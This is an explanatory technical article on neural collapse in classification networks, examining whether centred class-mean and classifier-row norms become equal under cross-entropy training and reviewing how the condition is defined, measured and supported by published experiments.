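# Neural collapse under cross-entropy training: do feature norms become equal, and why?

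## What is neural collapse, and where do feature norms come into it?

Neural collapse is a regular geometric pattern in the last layer of a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and divided it into four parts, NC1 to NC4. In the fully collapsed state, all training examples of a class share one internal representation, and the class representations lie at equal distances from a common centre, as far apart as that allows. The equal distance from the centre is called the equal-norm condition, or equinormality (a norm is the length of a vector). The two questions here are whether networks trained in the usual way reach this condition, and what in the training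 would drive them there.

### A classifier and its loss

A classification network has two parts. All layers but the last compute a feature map, which turns an input (a photograph, say) into a list of p numbers, the feature h. The last layer is linear. For each of the C classes it holds a weight vector w_c, the classifier row, and a single number b_c, the bias, and from these it computes a score:

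z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The network picks the class with the highest score. The dot product w_c · h equals the length of the row w_c times the length of the feature h times the cosine of the angle between them, so a score can rise because the row grows, the feature grows, or the angle shrinks. Features usually have more coordinates than there are classes. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives 512 coordinates as typical when a ResNet, a standard image network, learns the ten classes of the photo collection CIFAR-10, and 2,048 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

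Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. The softmax function first turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The cross-entropy loss on an example whose correct class is y is then −log p_y, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average of this loss over the training set. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_y) gives a more useful form:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))), where the sum runs over all rival classes k ≠ y

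Only the differences z_y − z_k matter. These are the margins by which the correct class beats its rivals.

### Why the loss keeps falling after the last mistake

An example is classified correctly once all its margins are positive, but its loss can still be large. If there are ten classes and the correct class beats every other by the same margin, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.21, only slightly below the 2.30 from giving every class equal probability. The loss falls to 0.059 at a margin of 5 and 0.0004 at a margin of 10, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin.

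Once every example is classified correctly, multiplying all the scores by a number above one widens every margin and lowers the loss. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, notes that the loss tends to zero as that number grows without bound. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent produces this growth in a linear classifier on fixed features that it can separate perfectly. The weights grow forever, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The same paper shows a similar drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the training error stayed at 0%, while the loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.54. Most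 practical training uses weight decay, which works against this growth.

Papyan and colleagues define the terminal phase of training as the epochs after the training error first reaches zero. Some standard datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit, so the researchers counted the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. During this phase, the network's predictions on the training set barely change, but its features continue to shift. Neural collapse describes the arrangement they approach.

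### Class means and the simplex

Four definitions are enough to state the pattern.

- The class mean μ_c is the average feature of the training examples in class c.
- The global mean μ_G is the average feature over all classes.
- The centred class mean is the difference μ_c − μ_G: an arrow from the common centre to the class.
- The within-class variation Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, averaged over the classes. It is zero exactly when every example sits on its class mean.

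Papyan and colleagues use the same number of examples in every class, so the average over all examples equals the average of the class means. When classes have different sizes, the two averages differ, and anyone measuring the geometry has to choose one.

Many networks end their feature map with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coordinate of a feature is ever negative. Two such vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, but the collapsed geometry requires class means to be more than 90 degrees apart. The symmetry therefore appears only after the global mean is subtracted from the class means. The nonzero global mean does not harm the classifier because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the biases can compensate for it.

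The symmetric shape itself is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF: C arrows of equal length in which every pair has the same cosine, −1/(C−1). One can build it in three steps. Start with C arrows of length one, all perpendicular to one another. Subtract their average from each. Then stretch the results back to length one. In matrix form, with I the identity matrix and 1 the column of C ones, the arrows are the columns of

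M* = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C) 1 1ᵀ)

Any rotation or uniform rescaling of this set is also a simplex ETF.

With three classes, three arrows of equal length lie in a plane. They start from one point, 120 degrees apart, and their tips form an equilateral triangle. Four classes need three dimensions. The arrows run from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, and the angle between each pair is about 109.5 degrees. With ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees, and with 1,000 the arrows are almost perpendicular.

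No set of C equally spaced directions can be farther apart than those of a simplex ETF. If C unit vectors all have pairwise cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)q. This cannot be negative, so q cannot fall below −1/(C−1). The simplex ETF reaches this limit, so its vectors sum to zero.

### The four parts of neural collapse

In the statements below, "→" means "approaches as training goes on".

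- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. The features of each class gather at their class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex ETF: ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0 for every pair of classes c and k, and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_k − μ_G) → −1/(C−1) whenever c and k differ. The centred class means become equally long and spread out as widely as equal angles allow.
- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0. Here W is the matrix of classifier rows, M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, and the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rows and the centred means become the same set of arrows, up to one overall scale factor.
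- NC4, nearest-mean decisions: the class c with the largest w_c · h + b_c → the class c with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖. The network ends up choosing whichever class mean lies closest to the feature.

These statements describe a limit that no training run reaches, so collapse and the equality of norms are both matters of degree. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* that in runs of ordinary length the measured quantities level off at small values above zero, and that no rigorous criterion separates a collapsed network from one that is merely close.

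Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 together imply NC3 and NC4 if the last layer is the best linear classifier for the features it receives. Their proof covers "best" as either the least-squares solution or the maximum-margin solution that Soudry and colleagues had derived for cross-entropy.

Equal norms do specific work in the step to NC4. Write m_c for the centred class mean and g for the centred feature h − μ_G. The squared distance from the feature to a class mean is

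‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖g‖² − 2 g · m_c + ‖m_c‖²

The term ‖g‖² is the same for every class. If ‖m_c‖² is too, the class with the largest g · m_c has the smallest distance. Under NC3, with biases that cancel the global mean, that class also has the highest score.

With unequal norms, the two rules can disagree. Suppose that three centred class means lie in a plane at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), that the classifier rows equal them, and that the biases cancel the global mean. A centred feature at (0.2, 0.1) then scores 0.4 for the first class, −0.1 for the second and −0.3 for the third, so the network chooses the first class, which has the longest mean. But the feature is about 1.8 from that mean and only 1.5 from the second, so the nearest-mean rule chooses the second class.

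### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject use "feature norm" for several different things.

| Quantity | Formula | Under full neural collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a centred class mean | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ | Equal for all classes (the equal-norm condition, part of NC2) |
| Length of a classifier row | ‖w_c‖ | Equal for all classes (from NC2 and NC3 together) |
| Length of one example's feature | ‖h‖ | Equal within a class (from NC1), not necessarily between classes |
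| Feature scale | average of ‖h‖ over the examples | Any value |

The equal-norm condition applies to the centred class means. A matching condition applies to the classifier rows, and Papyan and colleagues tracked both in their experiments.

Even the definition varies between papers. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) states the condition for the class means without subtracting the global mean. This is harmless when the global mean is zero, as it is at the optimum of the simplified models that theorists study, but it can be badly wrong in a network with ReLU features. For example, if three centred means have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, adding a global mean of length 3 in the direction of one of them makes the uncentred lengths 4, 2.65 and 2.65, even though the centred means still satisfy the condition exactly. The biases can absorb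 the shift, leaving every score, and therefore the cross-entropy loss, unchanged.

Row lengths and feature lengths can also drift apart, because halving all the rows and doubling all the features leaves the scores unchanged if the biases stay fixed. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) treats this as a practical obstacle because, if weight decay acts only on the classifier, training can keep shrinking the rows and enlarging the features. This lowers the penalty and drives the loss towards zero without ever producing collapse. Equal row lengths also don't prove that the means have equal lengths unless NC3 holds, so Zhao and colleagues measure the two separately.

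The length of a single example's feature vector depends on the global mean, the centred class mean, and the example's deviation from its class mean. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied these lengths because they interfere with a common method for detecting inputs unlike the training data. In SwinV2-B, an image model with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied strongly both between and within classes, far more than a Gaussian model with the same class means and a shared covariance would predict. The variation within classes means that NC1 is far from complete in that model. The variation between classes suggests that the centred class means may also differ in length, but does not establish it, because the lengths were measured without subtracting the global mean.

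Finally, feature scale is the overall size of the features. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) tracks the average length of all training features and finds that it is near a characteristic value when collapse sets in, about 1.05 for a five-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Those runs began with cross-entropy but finished with a squared-error loss. The average could be 1.05 whether all ten class means have the same length or five are short and five are long. Rupa's measure of NC2 doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it uses only the angles.

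## What exactly does the equal-norm condition claim, and how is it measured?

Write r_c for the length of the centred class mean m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The equal-norm condition is then the limit

|r_c − r_k| → 0 for every pair of classes c and k

Papyan and colleagues state it in this form, but their graphs show a different quantity, the norm variation:

NC2_n = std(r_1, …, r_C) / avg(r_1, …, r_C)

The coefficient of variation of the lengths is their standard deviation divided by their average, and it is zero exactly when all the lengths are equal. *NECO* (2023), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, calls this ratio "equinormality". *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) computes it at hidden layers throughout a network.

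Suppose that four classes have centred means of length 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The average length is 1, and the squared deviations from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. Their average is 0.025, whose square root is 0.158. The norm variation is therefore about 0.16, even though the longest mean is 50% longer than the shortest.

### Differences or ratios?

The limit and the plotted measure agree if the average length settles at some positive value. Otherwise they can disagree. Adding 9 to each of the four lengths gives 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2, which leaves the differences unchanged but lowers the norm variation from 0.16 to 0.016. With lengths of t − √t and t + √t, the difference even grows without bound as t grows, while the norm variation, 1/√t, goes to zero. So if the norms keep growing, as they can under cross-entropy without weight decay, a falling curve doesn't establish the limit as stated.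 When norms shrink, the differences can shrink too without any fall in the norm variation. At 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, the largest difference is only 0.04, but the norm variation is still 0.16.

Dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their average gives a better measure of collapse, because a simplex ETF can have any size. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, plot the standard deviation without dividing by the average, so their curve measures the limit as literally written but also changes with the scale of the features. For language models, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) states the limit in logarithms of the lengths, which makes it a claim about ratios.

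Norm variation also has a weakness, because it averages over the classes while the limit applies to every pair of classes. If 999 of 1,000 classes have length 1 and the last has length 0.5, the norm variation is 0.016, the same as for the lengths between 9.8 and 10.2, even though one class is only half as long as the rest.

### When does the condition add anything to the angles?

NC2 also requires the cosine between any two centred means to approach −1/(C−1). The number of classes affects how much the equal-norm condition adds to this, because the centred means sum to zero whenever μ_G is the average of the class means.

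With two balanced classes, μ_G is the midpoint between the class means, so m_1 = −m_2. The lengths are equal and the cosine is −1, as required. All of NC2 therefore holds even for the class means of an untrained network, so measuring it is uninformative. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) shows that in a simplified model with two classes, the optimal mean features have equal lengths even if one class has more examples than the other. This result isn't trivial, because it concerns the means before centring, where the midpoint argument doesn't apply.

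With three classes, equal norms and correct angles are equivalent conditions. If all three lengths equal r, then m_3 = −(m_1 + m_2) gives r² = 2r² + 2 m_1 · m_2, so the cosine between m_1 and m_2 is −1/2. The same holds for the other pairs.

From four classes on, correct angles imply equal norms but not the other way round. Suppose that every cosine is exactly −1/(C−1). Taking the dot product of m_1 + … + m_C = 0 with the unit vector along m_c gives

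r_c − (1/(C−1)) · (sum of the other lengths) = 0

Each length is then the average of the others, so all the lengths must be equal. Equivalently, the only linear relation among the directions of a simplex ETF is that they sum to zero with equal weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, states NC2 using only the cosines, which in the exact limit already imply equal lengths.

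Centred means can have equal norms and sum to zero without forming a simplex ETF. For example, the means (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) meet both conditions and form the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners have cosine 0 and opposite corners have cosine −1, but in a simplex ETF with four means every pair has cosine −1/3.

In a trained network the cosines are never exact, so the norms can still vary. If no cosine is off by more than a small ε, the norm variation can be at most about ε(C−1)²/C. That is 8ε for ten classes but nearly 1,000ε for 1,000 classes, which hardly constrains the norms. For example, suppose 1,000 class means are all perpendicular to one another, half of length 1 and half of length 2. After their average is subtracted, every cosine is within 0.0016 of its target of −0.001, yet the norm variation is 0.33. So with many classes, the norms need to be measured separately,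 even when the angles are close to their targets.

The argument from angles to norms also depends on the choice of centre. If the classes have different sizes n_c and μ_G is the average over all examples, the weighted sum n_1 m_1 + … + n_C m_C is zero, instead of the plain sum. Perfect simplex angles would then force each r_c to be proportional to 1/n_c, so the norms could not be equal.

The classifier rows need not sum to zero, so their norms can differ even when their angles are perfect. For example, four rows can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with every cosine at −1/3, and have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. Equal row norms are therefore a separate claim. Zhao and colleagues track NC0, the length of the sum of the rows divided by the number of feature coordinates. When NC0 is zero, the argument from angles to norms applies to the rows as well.

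### Centred and uncentred lengths

Since μ_c = μ_G + m_c, the squared length of an uncentred class mean is

‖μ_c‖² = ‖μ_G‖² + r_c² + 2 μ_G · m_c

If all the r_c are equal, the uncentred lengths are equal only when μ_G · m_c is the same for every class. These dot products sum to zero, so they can all be equal only if each is zero, which means the global mean is perpendicular to every centred mean.

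Cross-entropy gives no reason to expect that, because the biases can absorb any global mean.

Equal uncentred lengths don't guarantee equal centred ones either. The class means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) all have length 1, but after centring their lengths are 1.05, 0.67 and 1.05. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* states the condition without centring and studies features normalised to a fixed length. Once these features collapse to their class means, the uncentred means have equal lengths by construction, but the centred lengths may still differ.

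### Measures of norms, angles and the whole shape

The formulas below are for class means. For the classifier rows, put w_c in place of m_c, and WWᵀ in place of MᵀM.

| Measure | Formula | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Norm variation (NC2_n for means, NC2W_n for rows) | std of the lengths ‖m_c‖ / average of the lengths | all lengths are equal |
| Spread of cosines | std of cos(m_c, m_k) over all pairs | all angles are equal |
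| Angle error (NC2_a for means, NC2W_a for rows) | average over all pairs of the absolute value of cos(m_c, m_k) + 1/(C−1) | all cosines are −1/(C−1) |
| Gram-matrix measure | ‖ MᵀM/‖MᵀM‖ − (1/√(C−1)) (I − (1/C) 1 1ᵀ) ‖ | the vectors form a simplex ETF |

Papyan and colleagues plot the norm variation, the spread of cosines and the angle error, each for both means and rows. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also measures norms and angles separately. For centred class means, the spread of cosines and the angle error can only reach zero together, because equal cosines and a zero sum imply both equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(C−1). This need not hold for rows. If they are all perpendicular, the spread is zero but the angle error is not. For the square, the norm variation is 0 and the angle error is 0.44.

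The Gram-matrix measure combines norms and angles in one number. The entries of MᵀM are the dot products m_c · m_k, with the squared norms on the diagonal. Dividing MᵀM by its own norm removes the scale. Zhu and colleagues use this measure for the rows, and Zhao and colleagues give a version for the class means.

A single number for NC2 as a whole, such as the Gram-matrix measure, can't show which part of NC2 has failed. If four class means lie at the corners of a square, the norm variation is 0. If three lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth at its centre, the fourth centred mean has length zero and the norm variation is 0.58. The Gram-matrix measure is 0.61 in both cases. For centred means, it depends only on how evenly they spread over the C − 1 dimensions available to them, and both arrangements fill two of the three dimensions evenly and leave the third empty.

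The formula also differs between papers. Kothapalli builds the matrix from class means already rescaled to length one, so this version measures only angles. Zhao and colleagues print an extra factor of 1/C². With ten classes, that factor would keep the measure below 0.015, but their reported NC2 values range from 0.14 to 1.15, so they can't have used the factor to compute them.

### Why no cut-off marks a collapsed network

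In practice, the measures level off above zero, so any cut-off for collapse would be a matter of choice. A single cut-off also wouldn't work for all the measures, because their scales differ. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the lowest values of NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 reached values ten times smaller, and the scales varied with the architecture and dataset. The researchers therefore compare each run with the value at initialisation, which represents no collapse, and the lowest value from any run, which represents collapse.

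Rupa sets cut-offs for NC1, not for equal norms, and bases them on what each kind of network could reach. NC1 must fall below 0.01 for networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU. The cut-off is 0.05 for shallow networks and for networks with the smoother activation functions tanh and GELU, because these level off between 0.03 and 0.08. Networks with SiLU activation didn't cleanly fall below either cut-off in 1,000 epochs. A network could meet any of these cut-offs with very unequal norms.

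A baseline is especially important for the norms because random vectors in high dimensions tend to have similar lengths even without training. Ten class means drawn from a Gaussian distribution with 512 independent coordinates of equal variance have a norm variation of only about 0.03. A low value at the end of training is therefore evidence that training equalised the norms only if the value was higher at the start.

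### Where the nearest-mean proof needs equal norms

The squared-error version of Papyan and colleagues' proof of NC4, the nearest-mean rule, uses equal norms twice. It starts from fully collapsed features, for which the best linear classifier is W = M†, the pseudoinverse of the matrix of centred class means. The biases subtract the effect of the global mean and add the same constant, 1/C, to every score. The proof first uses equal norms through NC2, which makes all the nonzero singular values of M equal, so M† = αMᵀ for some α > 0. Each row of W is then α times its centred class mean m_c, so the network picks the class with the largest m_c · g, where g = h − μ_G is the centred feature.

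The proof uses equal norms again when it turns this score into a distance. The squared distance also contains r_c², which cancels in the comparison between classes only if it is the same for all of them. The cross-entropy version of the proof starts from the maximum-margin classifier and ends with the same step.

Suppose now that the norms differ but the rows are still proportional to the means. The network then chooses the class with the smallest

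‖h − μ_c‖² − r_c²

This is a nearest-mean rule that favours classes whose means are farther from the global mean. Under the plain nearest-mean rule, the boundary between two classes runs through the midpoint of their means. The network's boundary is parallel to that one but runs through the global mean. The distance between them is |r_c² − r_k²| / (2‖m_c − m_k‖), and the rules rank the two classes differently only for features that lie between the two boundaries. For centred means at (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the boundaries are 0.32 apart.

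If the last layer is the least-squares optimum, unequal norms also break the proportionality. With a third centred mean at (−1, −1), the pseudoinverse has the rows (1/3, 0), (−1/6, 1/2) and (−1/6, −1/2). The longest mean has the shortest row, with norm 0.33 compared with 0.53 for the other two, so NC3 fails as well. The classifier still fits the training data perfectly, with a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

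NC4 is a poor test of equal norms, despite its place in the proof. Once every training feature equals its class mean, the nearest-mean rule classifies the whole training set correctly, whatever the feature lengths are. Any network with zero training error does too, so the two can disagree only on other inputs. Kothapalli measures NC4 by counting disagreements on the training set, while Papyan and colleagues count them on test images. Zhao and colleagues left NC4 out of their main analysis because they found that it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the measures of NC1 to NC3 showed collapse.

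## Do class norms become equal in image classifiers?

Class norms in ordinary image classifiers become more equal during training, but the published evidence doesn't settle how close to equal they get. The main source is still the study that named neural collapse, in which Papyan and colleagues tracked the variation in the norms of class means and of classifier rows for 21 combinations of network and dataset. They report that both fall during training, but they show this in graphs, without a table of final values. Later studies extend the measurement to vision transformers and hidden layers, again mostly in graphs.

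### The 2020 experiments

The study used seven image datasets and three families of convolutional networks. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, ResNets add shortcuts that skip layers, and DenseNets feed each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. The researchers chose the depth for each dataset by trial and error. The percentages below are test accuracies after the last epoch.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
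|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 5,000 | VGG11, 99.56% | ResNet18, 99.71% | DenseNet40, 99.70% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 6,000 | VGG11, 93.31% | ResNet18, 93.64% | DenseNet250, 94.35% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 4,600 | VGG11, 94.53% | ResNet18, 95.70% | DenseNet40, 95.93% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 5,000 | VGG13, 88.65% | ResNet18, 89.44% | DenseNet40, 91.19% |
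| STL-10 (photos) | 10 | 500 | VGG13, 68.00% | ResNet50, 70.24% | DenseNet250, 70.81% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 100 | 500 | VGG13, 63.85% | ResNet50, 66.21% | DenseNet250, 76.56% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 1,000 | 600 | VGG19, 50.12% | ResNet152, 64.45% | DenseNet201, 62.38% |

To give every class in a dataset the same number of training images, the researchers discarded part of MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet.

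They trained every network with cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images. Momentum was 0.9, so each step carried over most of the previous one. Weight decay was 0.0001 for ImageNet and 0.0005 for the other datasets. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They divided the learning rate, which sets the step size, by 10 at two points during training.

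The researchers also left out data augmentation and dropout, two common techniques that make a training set harder to fit. Without augmentation, the networks saw identical images in every epoch instead of randomly cropped or flipped versions. Dropout switches off random units during training. Omitting both made it easier to reach the terminal phase, but it makes the recipe less typical of practice. With augmentation, a ResNet18 usually gets well above 89% on CIFAR-10.

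The researchers tried 25 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.25 for each of the 18 combinations outside ImageNet, and ten between 0.01 and 0.25 for each of the three on ImageNet, for a total of 480 trained models. From each combination they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so the graphs show only 21 models. At selected epochs they passed all the training images through the saved network and computed the class means.

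### How far did the norms converge?

The norm graphs form a grid, with one cell for each pair of dataset and network. Each cell has one curve for the centred class means and one for the classifier rows. A vertical line marks the start of the terminal phase.

For this grid, Papyan and colleagues write that both coefficients of variation "decrease" as training progresses, whereas they describe the spread of the cosines as approaching zero and the angle error as converging to zero. They interpret the falling norm variation as a sign that the means and rows are converging to equal norms, but that is an inference about where the curves are heading. "Decrease" could describe a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 as well as a fall from 0.4 to 0.001, and at 0.1 the norms can still differ noticeably. If half the classes have short means and half have long ones, a norm variation of 0.1 makes the long ones about 22%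 longer.

The researchers also don't report how much of the fall happened before the terminal phase and how much during it. They describe continued collapse after zero error as a recurring theme across all their measures, including the norms. They place most of the improvement in robustness to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) in the terminal phase, but make no such statement about the norms. They also don't say whether the means or the rows end up more equal. They deposited their measurements in the Stanford Digital Repository, so others can compute these quantities without estimating them from the curves.

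Class means can have similar norms even before training, but the fall in the class-mean curves shows that training made the norms more equal.

The row curves are harder to interpret because rows start out nearly equal. The study used PyTorch, which by default draws each weight of a linear layer from a uniform distribution. For rows with 512 coordinates, this gives a norm variation of about 0.02 before training. If the networks started this way, a row curve that falls from a clearly higher value must have risen first, as early training made the rows of some classes longer than others. Later training would then have undone that difference.

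Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in all their runs. Kothapalli describes cross-entropy experiments by Ji and colleagues (2021) that trained ResNet18 and VGG13 without this penalty on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Kothapalli takes these results as confirmation that cross-entropy can lead to collapse without an explicit penalty. They support equal norms only indirectly, since equal norms are one part of collapse, and all four datasets have only ten classes.

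### Vision transformers

The most recent paper to measure norms separately is *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. Its attention heads mix information between tokens by adding weighted averages of them. Zhang and Papyan replaced some of these heads with "Laplacian" heads, which instead use the difference between a token and the weighted average. They trained a 12-layer model, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for 300 epochs, with 0 to 12 Laplacian heads per layer.

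They plot the norm variation of class means and classifier rows separately from the angle error for all three datasets. They conclude that the projected tokens form a clearer simplex as the number of Laplacian heads grows, but they draw no separate conclusion about norms and give no numerical values for them.

Three features of the experiment make the norm curves hard to compare with those from 2020.

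First, the formula uses class means without subtracting the global mean, which can hide large differences between classes. If four centred means have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, their norm variation is 0.16. Adding a global mean of length 10, perpendicular to all of them, gives uncentred lengths between 10.03 and 10.07. The norm variation falls to 0.0016, a hundred times smaller, although the differences between classes haven't changed. The curves for classifier rows don't have this problem, since rows need no centring.

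The training recipe matters too. Zhang and Papyan used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, throughout training, so the network never trains on the plain task of giving each original image its one correct label. Zero training error therefore doesn't mark a terminal phase the way it did in 2020. They used the AdamW optimiser for the two CIFAR datasets and LAMB for ImageNet. For ImageNet they also used a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

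The standard ViT-B was far from collapsed. Zhang and Papyan divided the variance of its tokens into differences between classes, between images of one class, and between tokens of one image. In models with six or fewer Laplacian heads per layer, images of the same class differed much more than the class means did. The two parts became similar, or the class differences became larger, only when Laplacian heads replaced most of the standard ones. The standard model still reached 95.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.45% on ImageNet. So a vision transformer can classify well without coming near NC1, and there is no strong reason to assume that its class norms are equal.

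Rupa trained a much smaller vision transformer on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. It reached 98.8% test accuracy and an NC2 of about 0.05, but this NC2 covers only angles. The paper also reports a coefficient of variation of 1.0% for the feature norm. This describes how the average feature length varies across three training runs that differ only in their random seed (12.67 ± 0.13), not how the lengths of the ten class means vary within one network. The experiment therefore does not measure whether class norms are equal. A normalisation layer just before the classifier also partly fixes the average length by holding it near √128, or about 11.3.

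*NECO* covers larger transformers, ViT-B/16 and SwinV2, pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on smaller datasets. It reports that NC1 and NC2 tend towards zero in networks with many more parameters than they need. That agrees with the 2020 result, although it concerns NC2 as a whole rather than norms alone. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in SwinV2-B vary strongly between classes, which is evidence against equal norms, but those lengths were uncentred.

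### Do norms become equal before the last layer?

Parker and colleagues studied how much of the collapse is already present in earlier layers. They trained three ReLU networks: a fully connected network with six layers of 4,096 units (MLP6), a VGG11 and a ResNet18. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with balanced classes and no augmentation. After training, they froze each network, passed the training images through it, and computed the norm variation of the centred class means at every layer of interest. They also computed it at initialisation as a baseline for each layer.

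In most of these networks, the norms became more equal with depth, roughly linearly. Within-class variation instead fell in the early layers and then levelled off, so the early layers did most of the grouping of images by class, while the deeper layers continued to adjust the positions of the classes. The continued improvement in deep layers was more widespread for the angles than for the norms. Results were largely the same for networks with tanh or leaky ReLU activations.

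The number of activations per layer probably doesn't explain the trend. Random vectors have more similar lengths when they have more coordinates, and the early layers of a convolutional network usually have the most. A first layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 activations. The norms of ten Gaussian vectors of that size would vary by only about 0.003, compared with 0.03 for vectors with 512 coordinates. This effect alone would make norms look less equal in deeper layers, the opposite of what Parker and colleagues found. It doesn't arise in MLP6, where all hidden layers have the same width.

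The study is only indirect evidence about cross-entropy, though. Parker and colleagues trained with squared error, partly because earlier work had found stronger collapse with it. Squared error gives each score a fixed target, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so it doesn't push scores to keep growing as cross-entropy does. The networks trained on CIFAR-100 also showed no significant fall in within-class variation, and the researchers identified harder datasets as an area for further work.

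The table lists these measurements by training set-up. None of the three studies that plot norm variation prints a final value.

| Study | Data | Network | Loss | Optimiser | Final norm variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Papyan | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B | Cross-entropy with mixup | AdamW | Graphs only; class means not centred |
| Zhang and Papyan | ImageNet | ViT-B | Binary cross-entropy with mixup | LAMB | Graphs only; class means not centred |
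| Rupa | MNIST | Small vision transformer | Cross-entropy, then squared error | AdamW | Not measured between classes |
| Parker and colleagues | Five datasets, up to 100 classes | MLP6, VGG11, ResNet18 | Squared error | SGD with momentum | Graphs only; mostly lower in deeper layers |
| Papyan and colleagues | Seven datasets, up to 1,000 classes | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | Cross-entropy | SGD with momentum | Graphs only; lower than at the start |

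### Training images and test images

All the norm curves from 2020 are for training images, and collapse is weaker on test images. When a ResNet18 learns CIFAR-10, for example, the features of the training images gather tightly at their class means, while those of the test images stay spread out. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), Han, Papyan and Donoho discuss their later experiments with squared error on three networks and five datasets. They observed collapse on test data, "but at a much slower rate". They were describing collapse as a whole and gave no separate figure for norms.

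There is a simple reason to expect less equal norms on test images, even in a network that has collapsed perfectly on its training set. Suppose that every correctly classified test image of class c lands on the training mean of that class, and that a share e_c of its images land on the means of the other classes instead, spread evenly among them. The centred training means sum to zero, so the average of the other C − 1 means is −m_c/(C−1). Measured from the training centre, the test mean of class c is then

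(1 − e_c) m_c − e_c m_c/(C−1) = (1 − e_c · C/(C−1)) m_c

Errors therefore shorten the test mean. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, an error rate of 5% shortens it to 94% of its training length, and an error rate of 20% shortens it to 78%. Real errors are uneven, since a network confuses cats with dogs more often than with lorries, so they also change the directions of the test means. Even so, whenever some classes are harder than others, norms that are equal on the training set shouldn't be exactly equal on the test set.

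### Weak points in the evidence

The 480 models provide less evidence for equal norms than their number suggests. Fifteen of the 21 published cells have only ten classes, and with so few classes the angles nearly determine the norms. With 100 classes, the norm variation can be almost 1.4 even when every cosine is within 0.02 of its target. So only the six cells for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet provide a demanding test of equal norms separate from the angles. Even in those cells, the norm variation is averaged over the classes and could hide a few with unusually short or long means.

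The selection of runs is a smaller concern. Papyan and colleagues chose models by test error, not by how far they had collapsed. But a learning rate that gives good test accuracy may also give more equal norms, in which case the 21 models would look more collapsed than a typical one of the 480. They also trained each combination only once at each learning rate, so their results don't show how much the final norm variation depends on the random seed.

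The runs may also have been too short for the norms to become equal. The equal-norm condition describes the limit of training, but every run stopped after a fixed number of epochs, when the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its initial value. A curve that had levelled off by then may have reached its floor, or the steps may have become too small to move it. Zhao and colleagues mention both finite training and learning-rate decay in explaining why measures of collapse usually settle above zero. Longer runs at a steady learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

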